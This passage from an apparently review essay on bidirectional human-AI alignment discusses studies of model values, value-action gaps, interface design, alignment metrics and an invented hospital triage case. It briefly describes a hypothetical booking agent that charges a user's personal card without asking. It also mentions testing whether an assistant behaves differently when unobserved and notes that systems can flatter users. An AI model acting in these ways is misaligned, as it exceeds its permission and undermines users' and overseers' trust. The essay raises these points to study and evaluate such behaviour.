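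All five models had their lowest scores for India, possibly in part because people there rejected few values. The researchers also measured the distance between average ratings. For DeepSeek-R1, this distance was generally larger for India than for Germany, so there is probably some real difference. But only 16 people took part in each country, four for each kind of assistant.

The wording of the questions may also have widened the gap. People rated the values that an AI assistant should have, but a sample prompt in the paper's appendix tells the model to suppose it comes from the United States and asks how strongly it agrees with each value. A person could value wealth and still not want a medical assistant to care about it, so if the models were given prompts like this one, some of the disagreement comes from the difference between the questions.

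*ValueCompass* is a tool for the AI-side direction. It shows developers where a model's answers differ from people's, but it doesn't measure whether anyone understands the model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it records values at a single point in time, which they criticize earlier alignment research for doing.

### Stated values and chosen actions

People often fail to act on the values they profess, which psychologists call a value-action gap. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) looked for the same gap in language models. The study combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to make 132 scenarios. For each of Schwartz's 56 values in each scenario, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, which gave 14,784 actions. The study asked each model it tested whether it agreed with a value and, separately,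 to choose between the two actions.

They report "substantial misalignment", again using F1 scores. They also give the number of times a model's choice of action contradicted its stated value, which leads to a different ranking:

| Model | Average F1 score | Contradictions in 7,392 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 1,144 (15.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 1,053 (14.2%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 | 1,421 (19.2%) |

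GPT-4o-mini had the highest score, although GPT-4o contradicted itself less often. Across all the models, the stated value and the chosen action matched 81 to 86 per cent of the time. This match rate overstates the models' consistency because 70 to 80 per cent of the answers were "agree", and at those rates two unrelated sets of answers would match 58 to 68 per cent of the time. The F1 scores, however, understate the models' consistency.

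Some of the contradictions may come from how the researchers matched actions to values. In one example, a model disagreed with "social power" and then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines. The researchers counted this as endorsing social power, but many people would call it management. When 27 people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions and explanations, they judged 88 per cent of the actions correct. If the other 12 per cent don't express the intended value, they could account for much of the mismatch.

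One of the researchers also searched 7,106 contradictions for possible harms. The harms in the published table add up to 480, or about 7 per cent, and most are cases of discrimination. A model that picks a sentence describing an action has not taken that action, so these cases are warnings about what to test in a real system.

The study compares a model with itself, involves no users, and does not require the bidirectional framework. A small change that follows naturally from the framework would add the human-side direction. Researchers could show people a model's stated values, ask them to predict which action it will choose, and see whether their predictions improve after a month of using the model.

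### Interface design as alignment

Three papers by HCI researchers treat interface design as a way to align AI. *SPEAR*, by Tao Long and Lydia Chilton of Columbia University, gives five principles for people who work with AI agents. *Alignment Games*, by Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), describes how a person and an AI system can discover that they mean different things by the same word. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, by Danqing Shi of the University of Cambridge, is about the screens on which people judge a model's behaviour.

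| Paper | Tested on users? | Use of the bidirectional framework | Older sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPEAR* | No | Draws on it for two of the five principles | Research on conversation, shared work and Norman's two gulfs |
| *Alignment Games* | No | Its argument doesn't depend on it | Theories of conversation and of how people form concepts |
| *Building Intelligent User Interfaces* | No new test, but it discusses interfaces from earlier studies | Cites it for the general problem of alignment | A 1999 model of how software turns data into pictures |

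Long and Chilton take their first three principles (specification, process and evaluation) from an early version of Terry and colleagues' three-gulf model. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight. The agent finds that the company's payment account has expired, charges her personal card without asking, and reports that the flight is booked. It has treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays. A designer who followed the process principle would make the agent ask before charging the user's personal card.

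The other two principles, adaptation and recalibration, cover what happens over months of use, and *SPEAR* draws on Shen and colleagues and on Chen and colleagues for them. If the user once accepts a less convenient airport to save $100, the agent might make the same tradeoff on every later trip. Long and Chilton suggest that it should ask whether to keep doing so. Recalibration concerns the user's expectations. Someone who comes to rely on an agent's memory has adapted to it, but she is worse off if that memory is unreliable.

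Long and Chilton treat human adaptation as something that may or may not bring a person's expectations closer to what the agent can do, "not as alignment in itself". This is clearer than the framework's own account because it gives a standard that adaptation can fail to meet. But that standard is Lee and See's calibrated trust, and Long and Chilton say their questions are "not entirely new". They think the change is in the scale, opacity and independence of current AI systems.

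Subramonyam and colleagues propose that an AI system should display its interpretation of a request as a set of attributes, such as typography and imagery, with a value and a degree of importance for each. The user could then correct the interpretation instead of the output. In their example, a client asks for a poster to be changed to appeal more to a five-year-old. She imagines bold shapes and few words, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. If she replies that the poster is too childish, the system may change the colours when the problem is the amount of text.

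They list 34 "moves" for doing so, which fall into three groups:

- changing the information that the system works from, for example by telling it that people will see the poster from across a hallway
- changing how it reasons, for example by asking it to think of a children's museum instead of a birthday party
- changing the interpretation directly, for example by making readability more important than novelty

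The paper applies the moves to problems that users had reported with three earlier systems. One was a quiz generator, which teachers found had trouble identifying what to focus on in a textbook passage. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the generator could show what it counts as important, such as how often a name appears, and let the teacher choose cause and effect instead. They acknowledge that they don't know whether a difference in interpretation caused the problem, or whether their solution would work.

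They also warn that the displayed interpretation may not match what happens inside the model, so a teacher could edit it carefully and see little change in the questions. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of teachers the same passages, one with the display and one with an ordinary chat window, and counting how many attempts each group needs to get questions they would use.

Shi's paper makes the best case that interface design can affect training. He divides the work into five stages: choosing which outputs to show, turning them into a visual form, displaying them, letting people explore them, and recording their feedback. One of his examples is the study by Ouyang and colleagues, in which people ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to train on (9 × 8 / 2), compared with one pair from a screen that shows two answers. Because pairs from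 the same prompt are closely related, Ouyang and colleagues also had to change how they fed the pairs into training.

A newer example is DxHF, an interface that Shi and others built in 2025. It breaks two long answers into separate claims and draws lines between matching claims so that people can find the differences quickly. In an online study with 160 participants, it made people's choices about 5 per cent more accurate, but each choice took about 18 seconds longer. Developers would have to decide whether the added accuracy is worth collecting fewer choices in the same amount of time.

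Shi wrote the paper for the framework's 2026 workshop, which gave him an audience, but his method comes from data visualisation. The paper also deals only with improving people's feedback to the model.

### Measuring both directions

In their proposal for the CHI 2026 workshop, Shen and colleagues still asked, "How should bidirectional alignment be measured—both technically and socially?" The two directions have different goals, so a single score may not be enough.

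Li and Song had already proposed a single number, the Bidirectional Alignment Score, for the simulated partners in *Co-Alignment*. It combines five parts: how well each partner's behaviour can be predicted, how strongly performance responds to small changes in their shared code, how compatible their internal representations are, how safely they perform in unfamiliar conditions, and how efficiently they use resources. The formula for the first part is:

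mutual predictability = 1 − (error in predicting the human + error in predicting the AI) / 2

An error of 0 means perfect prediction, and an error of 1 means the prediction is no better than a guess. The result is 0.5 if the AI is perfectly predictable and the human completely unpredictable, but also if both are moderately predictable. A developer who saw only the result wouldn't know which partner needed attention.

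Relying on a system too much could also raise the score, because a nurse who accepts every suggestion without reading it is very easy to predict. The third part of the score requires access to the human's internal representations, which Li and Song could read from a neural network but which cannot be read from a real person. The efficiency part assumes a success rate of at least 90 per cent, but the average in their main task was 85.5 per cent.

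Other recent measures cover less:

- *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) offers a questionnaire of 13 items, with a short form of 6, on whether people think an AI agent understands their values and acts on them.
- *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (2026) plans a set of measures for software teams that include AI agents. The aim is to score alignment before the team starts work, whereas measures of collaboration require someone to watch the team working. The measures don't exist yet.
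- *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* proposes comparing a user's final text with the AI's earlier suggestions, to see how far they steered her. A close match could also mean that the suggestions were good.

The questionnaire measures people's impressions, which can be wrong when a system flatters them. The questionnaire would be more informative alongside an independent test of the agent's behaviour. If people rated an agent highly and it did badly on the test, they would be overestimating it, and researchers could check whether training or a better interface reduced the error.

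Existing benchmarks have a similar gap on the AI side. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) grades alignment benchmarks from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions, one of which comes from Terry and colleagues. A benchmark scores 0 on that dimension if it assumes the user's request is complete, and 2 if it explicitly measures something like asking for clarification. The audit finds that current benchmarks do too little to measure how people and models interact. It also calls the idea that alignment depends on interaction "no longer contested", so the framework's supporters may now need to argue for methods more than principles.

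Moghaddam and Alipour found the same shortage in research on AI systems that adapt to their users. They say researchers test single predictions or decisions, but seldom test whether repeated adjustment makes the human and the AI system work better together over time.

No well-known measure published since the workshop proposal scores both directions together in real users, though a less prominent one may. Yuan and colleagues came close in 2022 with their robot scouts, scoring each direction separately, so a gain in one couldn't hide the lack of a gain in the other.

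### Three teams in one hospital

An invented example shows what a researcher might measure because of the framework. A hospital's emergency department installs an AI assistant that suggests how urgently each patient needs care, and a nurse makes the final decision. Three teams evaluate it:

| Team | What it measures |
|---|---|
| HCI | Time spent on each patient; how often nurses accept right and wrong suggestions; whether they know when the assistant is likely to fail |
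| Alignment | How often the suggestions match the judgement of a panel of doctors, including in rare cases; whether they change when the assistant has signs that nobody is checking; whether its training rewarded anything the hospital doesn't want |
| Bidirectional framework | All of these, with the model's errors and the nurses' corrections measured together before and after every update; whether nurses' decisions become training data for the next version |

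Suppose the first version underrates 10 of every 100 urgent patients, all of them older people whose heart attacks cause no chest pain. The nurses learn to double-check such patients and correct 6 of the errors, so 4 patients wait too long. The hospital then installs a new version, which rates the older patients correctly but underrates 6 younger ones with severe infections. The nurses don't expect these errors and correct only 1, so 5 patients wait too long.

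The alignment team reports that the assistant's errors have fallen from 10 to 6 per 100 patients. The HCI team, which studied the nurses when they used the first version, reports that they correct 60 per cent of errors. Both reports are accurate, but combining them gives an estimate of 2.4 patients in 100 waiting too long, less than half the real number. The third team finds the problem because it retests the nurses when the model changes.

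The hospital might eventually notice the delays itself, but it would need records of roughly 7,000 urgent patients with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in delays from 4 to 5 in 100 patients. The third team could instead give nurses practice cases containing the assistant's known errors. Nurses now correct 17 per cent of these errors, down from 60 per cent, and a few dozen cases might be enough to reveal a drop that large.

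The third team would also study how the nurses' decisions affect the next round of training. If the hospital trains the assistant to match those decisions, the 5 errors that nobody corrected will count as right answers. The assistant and the nurses would then agree more often but keep making the same mistakes, much as people and the classifier did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces. The team would need the panel of doctors as an independent standard to detect this, because the growing agreement between the nurses and the assistant would look like progress.

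A good HCI or alignment team could take these measurements without having heard of the framework. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but its user less so, because she has learned when to distrust the old version and the new one makes different errors. They proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the hospital, the first version was right about 90 urgent patients in 100 and the new one is right about 84 of those, a score of 93 per cent. The hospital could have calculated this before installing the update, but it would still have had to test the nurses to learn how many of the 6 new errors they would catch.
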